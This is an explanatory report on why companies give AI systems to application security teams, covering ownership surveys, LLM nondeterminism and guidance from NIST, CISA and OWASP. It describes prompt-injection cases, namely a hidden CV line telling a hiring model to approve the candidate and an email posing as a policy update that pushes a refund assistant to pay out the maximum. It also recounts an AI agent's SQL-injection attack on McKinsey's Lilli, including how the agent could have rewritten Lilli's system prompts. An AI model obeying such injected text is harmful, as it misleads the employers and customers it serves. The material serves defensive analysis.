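# Why AI systems are assigned to application security, and what that means for managing their risks

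## What application security does and how AI models fail

Application security is the work of finding and fixing security flaws in the software a company builds or runs. The term also refers to the team that does this work. For most of the field's history, that software was ordinary code, such as websites, payment systems and phone apps. Companies now build language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into the same products, and some companies make the same team responsible for securing those models. The number of companies that do this is hard to estimate because most surveys refer only to "the security team".

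Application security teams follow an established procedure that depends on how ordinary code behaves, so their methods may not suit AI models. A language model can handle a request correctly hundreds of times and then get it wrong.

### Where the team sits

In a typical large company, application security reports to the chief information security officer (CISO), who heads security. IANS and Artico Search's *2024 Leadership and Organization Summary Report* (2024), based on a survey of 805 security executives, includes a generic chart of the people under a CISO. The head of application security appears beside the heads of identity and access management (who may log in to what), security operations (watching for attacks and responding to them), and governance, risk and compliance (policy, audits, regulators). Data scientists and product managers are not on the chart. They normally work for other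 executives, so the people who check an AI feature and the people who build it often have different bosses. This matters when only the data science team can make the change needed to fix a fault.

Separate application security teams exist mostly at large companies. Among firms with more than $6 billion in revenue, IANS and Artico Search found that 56% had 50 or more security staff, enough for dedicated teams. Among firms with $50 million or less, 88% had fewer than ten security staff in total. In midsize companies, one person usually covers several areas, which may include application security.

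Large companies also vary in how they organise security. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) finds no standard reporting line even for the CISO. The venture capital firm a16z describes companies where application security experts report to the chief technology officer rather than the CISO, and Forrester's *From Sedimentary To Strategic* offers five models for organising a security department. Application security commonly sits under the CISO, but a particular company may be organised differently.

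### The procedure for an ordinary flaw

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework that sets out what application security teams do. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft for public comment, does not prescribe tools or a fixed order of work. Its practices still fall into a natural sequence, which is easiest to see by following one flaw.

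An online shop might have a search box where customers look up their orders. The classic danger is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C notes that one such field can let an attacker extract or modify the entire database behind a website.

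The work starts with a design review. Engineers model the threats by identifying what data the software will handle, who might want it, and which parts need the closest scrutiny. Then a qualified person who was not involved in the design, or an automated check, confirms that the design meets the security requirements and addresses the identified risks. For the shop, a reviewer would ask what happens to the text that customers type into the box.

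The next step is testing before release. People and tools check the code for known kinds of mistake. Testers also run the program, feed it malformed input (fuzz testing) and, where the stakes justify the cost, imitate a real attacker (penetration testing). Suppose a tester enters a fragment of database language and gets back other customers' orders. The tester records the flaw in the issue tracker that developers use for their other work and gives it a severity rating. Booth and colleagues suggest basing the rating on how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow.

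Then somebody decides what to do about it. The company may accept a minor risk, or put a temporary protection in place while it waits for a proper repair. A developer can properly repair SQL injection by rewriting the database query as a parameterised query, after which, as David C explains, the database engine can never interpret the customer's text as a command. The tester enters the same fragment again, confirms that it no longer works, and closes the record. Booth and colleagues also recommend adding a test for the flaw to the automated suite, so that a later change cannot bring it back unnoticed, and searching the rest of the software for the same mistake.

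This works because of three assumptions that rarely need stating. The flaw has a location, here the line that builds the query, so the team knows what to change and whose job it is. Anyone can reproduce the flaw, because the same fragment causes the same leak on the tester's machine and, days later, on the developer's. Fixing the flaw removes it, so one clean retest is good evidence that the fix worked.

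Ordinary software does not always fit this procedure neatly, since some bugs depend on timing and appear only now and then. Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to do something the system's rules forbid, also need not come from faulty code. Booth and colleagues include bad configuration settings, mistaken assumptions about trust and outdated risk analysis among their sources. But each of these can be traced to a setting or a decision that someone can find and change, which is nearly all the procedure requires.

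### How a language model produces its output

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model calculates these probabilities using billions of numbers adjusted during training. Programmers don't write a rule for each case, so if the model gives a wrong answer about a refund, there is no line of code about refunds to correct.

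One reason the same input can give different results is that the software usually picks each token at random, roughly in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. Developers can turn this off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. In principle, the same input should then give identical answers.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested that expectation in September 2025. The company's researchers sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens and then split: 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". (Both are right, as it happens.)

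The answers varied because a server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the same diagnosis and adds a deterministic mode to SGLang, a program for running models.

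Variation in a model's answers to identical requests is partly an engineering choice. A company that runs its own model can pay to remove it, while one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the vendor offers.

Sensitivity to wording is a separate problem, and making a model's calculations repeatable does not fix it. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) defines prompt sensitivity as the way changes to the input, even seemingly irrelevant ones, can lead to significantly different output. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls the effect well documented and summarises earlier measurements. In one from 2024, researchers ran more than 6.5 million test instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Those models are now old, so it would be a mistake to apply the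 specific figures to current ones.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) separates the effect of repeating a prompt from the effect of rewording it. The experiment gave models the same genetic data and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even though each prompt gave highly stable answers when repeated. A tester could therefore send one message a hundred times, get a hundred correct replies, and still know little about how the model will respond to a customer who phrases the request differently.

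### Statistical failure and prompt injection

A statistical failure is a wrong or unsafe model output that occurs with some probability and that nobody can trace to one faulty line of code. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can fail this way, because the probability then lies in the inputs. Some share of the messages customers send will produce a bad output, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

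Some faults in AI products are conventional vulnerabilities in the code around the model. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Lai and Spring describe AI as software that makes predictions by "statistical reasoning" and add that attackers already know how to exploit these. Such vulnerabilities have locations and fixes, and the usual procedure handles them well.

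Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attacker does not need access to the system. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model in a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, and it is possible because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common flaws are standard reading in application security, uses a broader definition that also covers a legitimate user whose input happens to change the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. The narrower definition, which requires an attacker, is more useful for distinguishing prompt injection from statistical failure.

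The two overlap, since an injected instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* says it is unclear whether any prevention can be fool-proof because of the "stochastic influence" in how models work.

The practical damage from prompt injection is harder to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked it first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks, for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had seriously tried.

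### Three things companies call "AI security"

When a company says that its security team looks after AI, it can mean quite different work.

AI security may refer to employees' use of outside AI tools, such as a salesperson pasting a customer contract into a public chatbot. Confidential data could leave the company this way, and companies can reduce that risk with approved tools, access controls and training. Hunt Scanlon, a recruitment trade publication, classifies controls on how employees use AI systems as part of corporate security, which is separate from the function that grows as a company builds AI into its products.

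It may also mean the models a company trains itself. Securing them includes protecting the training data and the finished model from theft or tampering. A supplement to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* adds practices for AI model development. A company that buys access to a vendor's model leaves most of this work to the vendor.

This section is mainly about AI features built into products, such as a search function that summarises results, a coding helper or a support assistant. They ship as part of the company's own software, so they can reach application security the same way as any other release. OWASP (2026) maintains a list of language model risks for applications of this sort, intended for developers, architects, security teams and CISOs.

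### A support assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-support assistant that reads 20,000 emails a month and can issue refunds. The assistant uses a model that the retailer rents from a vendor. When an email arrives, ordinary code looks up the customer's order and combines it with the refund policy and the email's text in a single prompt. The model produces a reply and sometimes also a request to the refund tool with an order number and an amount. Ordinary code passes the request to the payment system. The assistant is an agent because it takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

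A refund tool might accept an amount larger than the customer paid. This is a conventional vulnerability, caused by a missing check in the code. A developer can add the check in an afternoon, and a tester can confirm that it works.

Or the assistant might refund a whole order when the customer wrote that the parcel came late but everything is fine. The same message in slightly different words would have got only a polite thank-you. No one attacked the system, and there is no line of code to correct. At this volume, a mistake made once in a thousand emails happens about twenty times a month.

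Or a stranger might send an email with a hidden instruction, disguised as a policy update, to approve the maximum refund. David C advises against giving a model that processes email from strangers access to privileged tools. But the retailer needs the assistant to do both, because one that could not read customers' emails or could not issue refunds would leave the staff with most of the work they have now.

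## Who is responsible for AI security in companies

When the retailer's support assistant issues a wrong refund, someone has to find out why and decide what to change. Surveys cover responsibility for AI security in general, so they do not show which team usually does this. Their results also vary widely. In one, 84% of CISOs said they were responsible, while in another only 14.5% of respondents named the CISO or the security department. Most security departments probably do some of the work, but none of these surveys shows how often they pass it to application security.

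### What the surveys asked

Acuvity, which sells AI security software, surveyed about 275 senior staff in security, IT, risk and compliance at US organisations with more than 500 employees in August and September 2025. Its survey asked the most direct question, "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?", and allowed only one answer. The results appear in *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025), now published by Proofpoint, another security vendor. The chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's IT, came first with 29%, followed by the chief data officer (17.4%) and the infrastructure or operations team (15%). The chief information security officer (CISO) came fourth with 14.5%, ahead of the chief technology officer or engineering (12.3%) and shared responsibility (10.1%).

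The CIO's lead in AI security may not last. In The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders*, Acuvity's chief executive, Satyam Sinha, says companies usually work out how to adopt a new technology, which is the CIO's job, before they secure it. He expects responsibility to move to the CISO as companies come to understand the risks, but a single survey cannot show whether that move has begun.

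HackerOne's *The 15% Advantage* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. HackerOne sells security testing by outside researchers. Oxford Economics surveyed 400 CISOs for it in the US, the UK, Australia and Singapore in April and May 2025, and 84% said they were now responsible for AI security. Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, surveyed 650 CISOs worldwide and found that 96% oversee AI governance and risk across their company.

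Security teams take the lead in protecting AI at 53% of organisations, according to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance (*Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation*, 2025). Google paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The survey's announcement does not include the wording of the question, so "taking the lead" could mean setting policy, running tests or answering for the result.

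In November 2023 the Alliance, also with Google's funding, had asked a different question: who was responsible for deploying AI. *Google Cloud/Cloud Security Alliance Report* (Crouse, 2024) gives security teams 24% of the answers, IT 21%, data science or analytics 16%, a dedicated AI team 13%, senior management 9%, DevOps (the staff who release and run software) 8% and cross-functional teams 6%. Deploying an AI system is a different job from protecting it, so these figures don't show that security's share rose from 24% to 53% in two years.

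| Survey | Who answered, and when | Who paid | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouse, on the Cloud Security Alliance | 2,486 IT and security professionals and executives, November 2023 | Google Cloud | Security team is responsible for deploying AI | 24% |
| HackerOne | 400 CISOs, April to May 2025 | HackerOne | CISO is responsible for AI security | 84% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Google | Security team leads AI protection | 53% |
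| Proofpoint | About 275 US executives and senior managers, August to September 2025 | Acuvity | CISO or security department has primary responsibility | 14.5% |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs, published 2026 | Splunk | CISO oversees AI governance and risk | 96% |

### Why the results differ

Several people can be responsible for AI security at once, but Acuvity's respondents could name only one. At the retailer, the CIO might have chosen the model, the CISO might be responsible for stopping attacks on it, and application security might test the assistant before each release. A manager there could reasonably name the CIO when asked who has primary responsibility, and the CISO would say yes when asked whether AI security is part of the job. Acuvity's survey would then list the CIO as responsible and HackerOne's would list the CISO, though both answers would be true. Where the CISO works under the CIO,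 some respondents may also choose "CIO/IT Org" even though the security team does the work.

The results also depend on who answers. HackerOne and Splunk surveyed only CISOs, while Acuvity included CIOs and chief data officers, who may see AI security as their own responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents came mainly from its own audience, people already interested in cloud security, as one of its researchers explains in Techstrong TV's *AI Security*.

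Other surveys show that the answer can depend on a person's job. *Just Launched*, from Checkmarx, a vendor of application security tools, reports that about 27% of CISOs and developers said the use of AI to write code was "standardized and governed", but only 12% of application security managers agreed. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 senior security leaders. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. This gap is only suggestive, because the sample of leaders is small and the two groups may work at different companies.

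Respondents may also have had different kinds of AI security in mind. A CISO who only controls employees' use of public chatbots can truthfully claim responsibility for AI security. In TechTarget's *From security to trust*, Aaron Weismann, the CISO of a US health system, says his team owns the risk to information, while legal and compliance staff handle regulation, data scientists handle the accuracy of models, and product teams handle adoption. If the retailer divided the work this way, its security team would probably handle a hidden instruction in an email, and its data scientists would handle a misread email.

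Press accounts can widen a claim further. HackerOne's report refers to "AI security" in one place and "AI security and safety" in another. SecurityBrief UK described the same 84% figure as responsibility for "AI safety", a phrase that HackerOne's co-founder also used in the article. AI safety normally includes harm that no attacker causes, so readers could think CISOs had accepted a much larger job than HackerOne's headline figure covers.

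Technology companies funded all five surveys in the table. Their funding can influence which questions a survey includes and which results get the headlines, though it does not make the answers false. In its report, HackerOne advises CISOs to use outside experts to test their AI systems, a service that HackerOne sells. HiddenLayer (2026), another AI security vendor, reports that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. In an earlier report, it found that 76% had an ongoing internal debate. Those figures fit the scattered results above, but HiddenLayer has an interest in showing the problem because it sells a remedy.

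Poor reporting is another reason for caution. Acuvity's report describes its question about likely AI incidents as allowing one answer, but the percentages add up to 301%, so respondents must have been able to choose several. The shares for primary responsibility add up to 98.3%, which fits a question with one answer.

### How many companies have a dedicated team

Surveys disagree just as much about whether companies have a separate team for AI security. Microsoft's *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security* reports that 45% of respondents have a dedicated team and another 35% plan one. More than six in ten said the team reports, or will report, to someone who makes security decisions. SandboxAQ, which also sells security products, found a dedicated team at only 10% of companies in a 2025 survey of more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and the EU. BetaNews' *Just six percent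 of CISOs have AI protection in place* reports that existing IT or security teams handle the work at most of the others. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026*, 78% of CISOs say they have created dedicated security teams for AI agents.

The three surveys probably don't all measure the same thing. Agents are only one kind of AI system, so if "dedicated team" meant the same in each survey, the share of companies with a team for agents should be no larger than the share with a team for AI security as a whole. Some companies will have created teams between surveys, but much of the gap more likely exists because "team" has no fixed meaning. Two application security engineers who spend most of their week on AI features might count as a dedicated team at one company and as ordinary security staff at another.

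### Policies are more common than tests

IANS and Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. IANS advises security executives and Artico Search recruits them, so neither depends on selling AI security software. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search, emphasizes this in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026), saying that most data on AI risk comes from vendors. However, both companies' business depends on CISOs, who gave all the survey's answers.

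Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% said their company had clearly defined who owns AI governance, against 40% of those who were pessimistic. In the same survey, 81% of the optimists owned the AI security budget, against 50% of the pessimists. Naidu's *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding* gives the same figures as Lagonsin. Clear ownership may make CISOs more confident, or well-run companies may have both clear ownership and confident CISOs, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

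The same survey shows how much protection is in place. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 66% of organisations had a separate AI policy and 61% were aligning their work with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Far fewer had technical controls:

- 31% logged and monitored the prompts sent to models.
- 19% had ways to detect and defend against prompt injection.
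- 16% used AI red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or misbehave, or similar adversarial testing.
- 15% filtered what models produced or put other limits on their responses.

About 71% of the 113 CISOs had not yet tested their AI systems adversarially, and 37% said this was not currently a priority. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* describes the 71% as organisations that "haven't tested their AI systems at all", which is a much stronger claim. The retailer could check a thousand of the assistant's refund decisions for accuracy and still belong to the 71% if nobody had tried to attack the assistant. The sample is also small, so even if it were random, the true figure could be anywhere between about 63% and 79%.

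HackerOne's surveys also found little testing. In its 2025 survey, 84% of CISOs claimed responsibility for AI security, but only one in three included AI systems in their offensive testing (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses). Another 52% intended to do so within a year. A later HackerOne survey of more than 300 security leaders found that 89% of organisations lacked comprehensive testing for AI systems (Williams, 2026, *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*). This is compatible with IANS's lower figure, since a company that has attacked its chatbot once has done some adversarial testing but has no comprehensive programme. A CISO's claim to be responsible for AI security is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested a particular product.

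### Whether any survey names application security

None of the ownership results above has a separate figure for application security. Acuvity's report mentions it only as an example of an area that CISOs normally control or oversee. In Splunk's survey, 85% of CISOs said they were in charge of a related area, DevSecOps, which means building security checks into the way a company develops and runs software. Since 96% also oversee AI governance, at least 81% must oversee both. But a CISO who oversees both can still assign the AI work to a different team from the one that handles DevSecOps.

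Application security does not always report to the CISO, so knowing which executive is responsible for AI security is not enough to establish whether application security handles it. Among Acuvity's respondents, 14.5% named the CISO and 12.3% named the chief technology officer or engineering, and both groups could include companies where application security does the work.

Some newer surveys focus on application security, but their published findings do not cover who is responsible for AI security. StackHawk's *2026 AI Era AppSec Survival Guide*, from a vendor of application testing tools, reports that 77% of respondents are building AI components into their applications. This suggests that AI features are common in the products that application security teams look after, but it does not show who is responsible for the model's behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance's *2026 State of Modern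 Application & AI Security*, a survey of more than 900 people, covers application security and AI security in one report, which at least shows that the Alliance sees them as related.

Job advertisements and organisation charts could provide more direct evidence, but the available examples are too general. Hillary Baron, who led the Alliance's 2024 report, told Crouse that employers had begun to advertise for AI security architects and engineers, but those titles do not indicate which team the new employee would join. The chart from IANS and Artico Search is generic, so it does not show how many companies make their head of application security responsible for AI. The available evidence is not a sound basis for estimating the share of companies that assign AI to application security, and a percentage quoted for it is likely to be a figure about security departments as a whole.

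### What practitioners have said since 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning models. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's systems. At some organisations one person held both roles, and at others the two people worked in the same team or in different ones. All 28 organisations said that the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it.

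Most organisations in the study lacked the tools and knowledge to secure their models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries had already been tested against such attacks, because large companies had released them. Organisations that rented models tended to expect the provider to deal with security. The study left out start-ups and included many organisations in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so it may not represent companies in general.

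Later studies looked at what individual practitioners knew. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Those who already knew something about machine learning security perceived the threats differently from those who did not. Organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. A company that had never noticed an attack and did not expect one would therefore be poorly protected.

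Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners for a 2023 study whose title begins "Security is not my field, I'm a stats major". According to Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, its main finding was that practitioners knew little about attacks on models because they had seldom encountered such attacks or the tools for studying them. They also describe a study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, in which security was a lower priority than making the product work. Bieringer and colleagues found that people in small companies often could not distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security threats.

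Kakkad and colleagues then ran their own survey, published in February 2026. They report that participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, and that a background in machine learning made no such difference. If that is right, a company that leaves security to the people who build its models may overlook attacks. But the survey had only 12 participants, and ten of them had worked in machine learning, leaving two for comparison. The two tests for a security background gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and one of the tests for machine learning gave 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With so few people, one different answer could move a result across that cut-off. The researchers recruited some participants through a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

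Since 2020, responsibility for AI security has become a normal part of many CISOs' jobs, and some companies have created teams for it. The threat has changed too. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, they most often chose tampering with training data, and prompt injection was not on the list. Testing may have become more common. Three of 25 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they secured their machine learning systems, and 29% of those in the 2026 IANS survey had done some adversarial testing, but the questions and samples are too different to measure a trend. Skills gaps and a limited understanding of the risks are still among the main obstacles to deploying AI securely, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025).

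## Why AI systems are assigned to application security

The surveys of who is responsible for AI security do not explain how companies choose a team. The likely reasons are how companies build AI products and the guidance that security staff follow. Much of this public guidance treats AI as a kind of software. It is plausible, though inferred, that this leads companies to choose application security, since that team already handles software security.

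### AI arrives inside an application

Most of the retailer's support assistant is ordinary code around a rented model. The consulting firm McKinsey's internal chatbot, Lilli, also combines the company's own software with outside models. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told The Stack in early 2025 that Lilli used OpenAI models to make the firm's documents searchable and a Cohere product to refine the search results.

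Companies already review and test application code before release, and in that review a call to an AI model looks much like a call to a payment provider or any other outside service. Application security therefore takes on the work when the first AI feature arrives for review, and the company may never formally decide who should secure its AI.

This explanation is inferred from how the products are built, and it best fits companies that rent a model. A company that trains its own models may have a separate release process for them, run by data scientists. Even for a rented model, the release process covers only part of the risk, because it starts when the company changes its software. If the vendor updates the model, the retailer's assistant may start answering differently even though the retailer has released nothing.

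### CISA's argument that AI is software

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has officially argued for treating AI as software. In a post that OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (August 2023) covered, Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software system, and that companies should make all software secure from first design to retirement. AI developers should therefore use existing practices for designing, testing and maintaining secure software.

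Lai and Spring say that AI developers have often avoided these practices and so built up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone has to fix later. Their examples are everyday security work. Software that opens a model file should protect against malicious code hidden in it. Flaws in AI systems should be listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a product's list of components should include its models and their data.

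They also argue that developers should start with existing security practices, because problems specific to AI are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". Suppose an attacker wants to change what a model produces. The attacker could use an adversarial input, which is designed to make the model misread it, for example to hide an object from security camera software. The attacker could also break into the system that runs the model. If breaking in is easy, better protection against adversarial inputs will achieve little.

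Lai and Spring concede that adversarial inputs are "practically different" from ordinary input validation, even if the two are similar in concept. Input validation means checking that data has the expected form before a program uses it. A shop can reject an order quantity that is not a whole number, but developers have no comparable rule for recognising every image that will fool a model. They also accept that some existing practices will need additions for AI. Their argument supports starting with established methods but does not show that those methods are enough.

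The recommended order makes most sense when breaking into the system is at least as easy as attacking the model, as is often true when a server has a known, unpatched flaw. It makes less sense for the support assistant, because a stranger can send text to the model by email, however well the retailer protects its servers. Securing the servers also doesn't stop the assistant from misreading an honest customer's message.

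CISA has continued to treat AI as part of software security. In October 2023, CISA and its partner agencies extended their secure-by-design guidance to makers of AI systems and models (CISA, 2023). CISA has also explained how AI red teaming fits into existing methods of software evaluation. Lai and Spring do not say which team should do the work, so a company that accepts their argument must still choose one, and application security is an obvious candidate.

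### NIST's standard for generative AI

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), also known as NIST SP 800-218A, turned the general principle into specific tasks. It supplements the Secure Software Development Framework, which sets out the procedure application security already follows. The framework calls for companies to restrict access to their code, and the supplement extends this to models and their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The supplement also adds AI red teaming to the framework's testing and recommends testing a model again after retraining or when developers add a new data source.

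The supplement has 48 tasks, of which 42 come from the general framework, some reworded, and six are new. Ten of the 42 have no additions for AI, including the independent design review and the search for similar flaws elsewhere in the software. An application security team would therefore recognise most of the document as its own procedure.

However, five of the six new tasks concern training data or model weights, which a company that rents a model mostly leaves to the vendor. Booth and colleagues address only cybersecurity risk and exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems. They say companies should manage other risks, including privacy, intellectual property and bias, by other means. Their advice on roles covers model development, model operations and data science, so the supplement is a weak basis for assigning all the work to one security team.

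NIST extended its standard to generative AI, but the effect on how companies assign the work is inferred. Government purchasing is one way the extension could have had an effect. At a NIST workshop in January 2024, Spring (2024) proposed adding the generative AI practices to the form on which software suppliers to the US government declare how they develop their products. If the government had adopted the proposal, the staff who already complete that form would have had a direct reason to include AI.

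### The OWASP list

Many application security teams already use OWASP's lists of common flaws, and its list for language models began as an imitation of one of them. Steve Wilson, who founded the language model list, describes its origin in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In spring 2023 he gave ChatGPT several examples from OWASP's list of web application vulnerabilities and asked it to draft a similar one for language models. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

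OWASP later made the connection with application security explicit by giving the project flagship status, which it reserves for a few projects that serve its core mission (OWASP, 2025). Andrew van der Stock, the foundation's director, said that mission is "to advance application security". The 2026 edition passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026). NIST's supplement also links many of its tasks to entries in an earlier edition, so a team that follows the standard will come across the list.

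The list's origins and popularity are well documented, but its influence on who does the work is not. Download figures do not show which teams use it, and OWASP wrote it for other groups as well as security teams. A familiar format can also encourage teams to treat a new problem like an old one. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, something developers could largely avoid with enough care. He said this assumption had proved false, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also objects to the comparison.

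### Budget, tools and the power to stop a release

A new AI security team needs staff, money and an agreement with other executives about what it may refuse. Application security teams often have these already, so a company can assign AI systems to them quickly, even if another team would suit the work better. This explanation is a reasonable inference, but it has the least documentary evidence of the five reasons.

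Booth and colleagues support the part about tools. They recommend automated security tools, defined criteria for security checks, and malware scans of models, all of which extend what application security already does for other software. They also advise companies to decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. They do not say who should pay for this or have the authority to stop a release. In the 2026 IANS and Artico Search survey, most CISOs who were optimistic about AI risk owned the AI security budget, but this doesn't show how much of it reached application security.

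Application security teams also differ between companies in their power to block a release. Some can refuse to approve a product, while others can only advise the executive who wants to launch it. Where the team can only advise, assigning AI systems to it adds a review but doesn't give the reviewers authority to stop a launch.

### Many faults in AI products are ordinary

The best argument for assigning AI systems to application security teams is that these teams already know how to fix many of the security faults in AI products, such as passwords left in code and programs with more access than they need.

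*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws, for software packages related to language models. The flaws broadly followed the same patterns as in other software, and the study found no type of coding weakness specific to language models. The most common type was injection, which includes flaws that let an attacker run commands or code. Missing login checks were also prominent in part of the sample. But advisories mainly record flaws in code, so they would not normally include an assistant's wrong refund decision.

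*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that most vulnerabilities in software built around language models were conventional. Of the vulnerabilities in which the model itself plays a part, 65.9% were four familiar types of injection and execution flaw, and 51.2% were critical, a much larger share than among the other vulnerabilities. Knowledge of injection flaws is therefore still useful when a model is involved.

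McKinsey's chatbot, Lilli, had a fault of this kind. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent to attack it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses through which programs send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those saved users' searches in a database.

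McKinsey's developers had protected the search text with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. But the names of the data fields still went directly into the database command, and the sender of a request could change them. The agent used the resulting error messages to work out the command's structure and, after 15 attempts, began receiving live data. According to CodeWall, the flaw gave access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files.

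McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed clients' data or confidential information. This does not necessarily contradict CodeWall's figures, which describe what the agent could reach, not what anyone read. But CodeWall has a commercial interest in a dramatic result, and D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the public record does not independently prove every figure.

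The ordinary repair procedure worked well once McKinsey knew about the flaw, because the fault was in a specific place and the company could close the exposed endpoints. The flaw was harder to find. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years. A widely used scanner that CodeWall tried also missed it. Assigning an AI product to the right team does not guarantee that the team will find even a conventional flaw.

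The possible damage went beyond stolen data. CodeWall says that the same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for how the model behaves, and that the agent could have changed them. An attacker could have altered the advice Lilli gave consultants without using an adversarial input or releasing any code. The case supports Lai and Spring's advice to secure the surrounding software first. It also shows why reviewing an AI system only when developers release code can miss a change in its behaviour.

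Fortune (2025) reported a simpler example from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wiz, a cloud security firm, found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories that anyone on the internet could open without a password. The application security team or the team that runs the company's servers could prevent this without knowing how the model works.

### What the classification changes

Treating an AI system as part of application security affects what people ask about it. A security reviewer normally asks who might attack the retailer's assistant, what data it can read and whether its refund tool has a limit. These questions could expose a missing check or an unnecessary permission. The reviewer might never ask how often the assistant misreads an honest email, or how many wrong refunds the retailer would accept. A data scientist would be more likely to start with the error rate.

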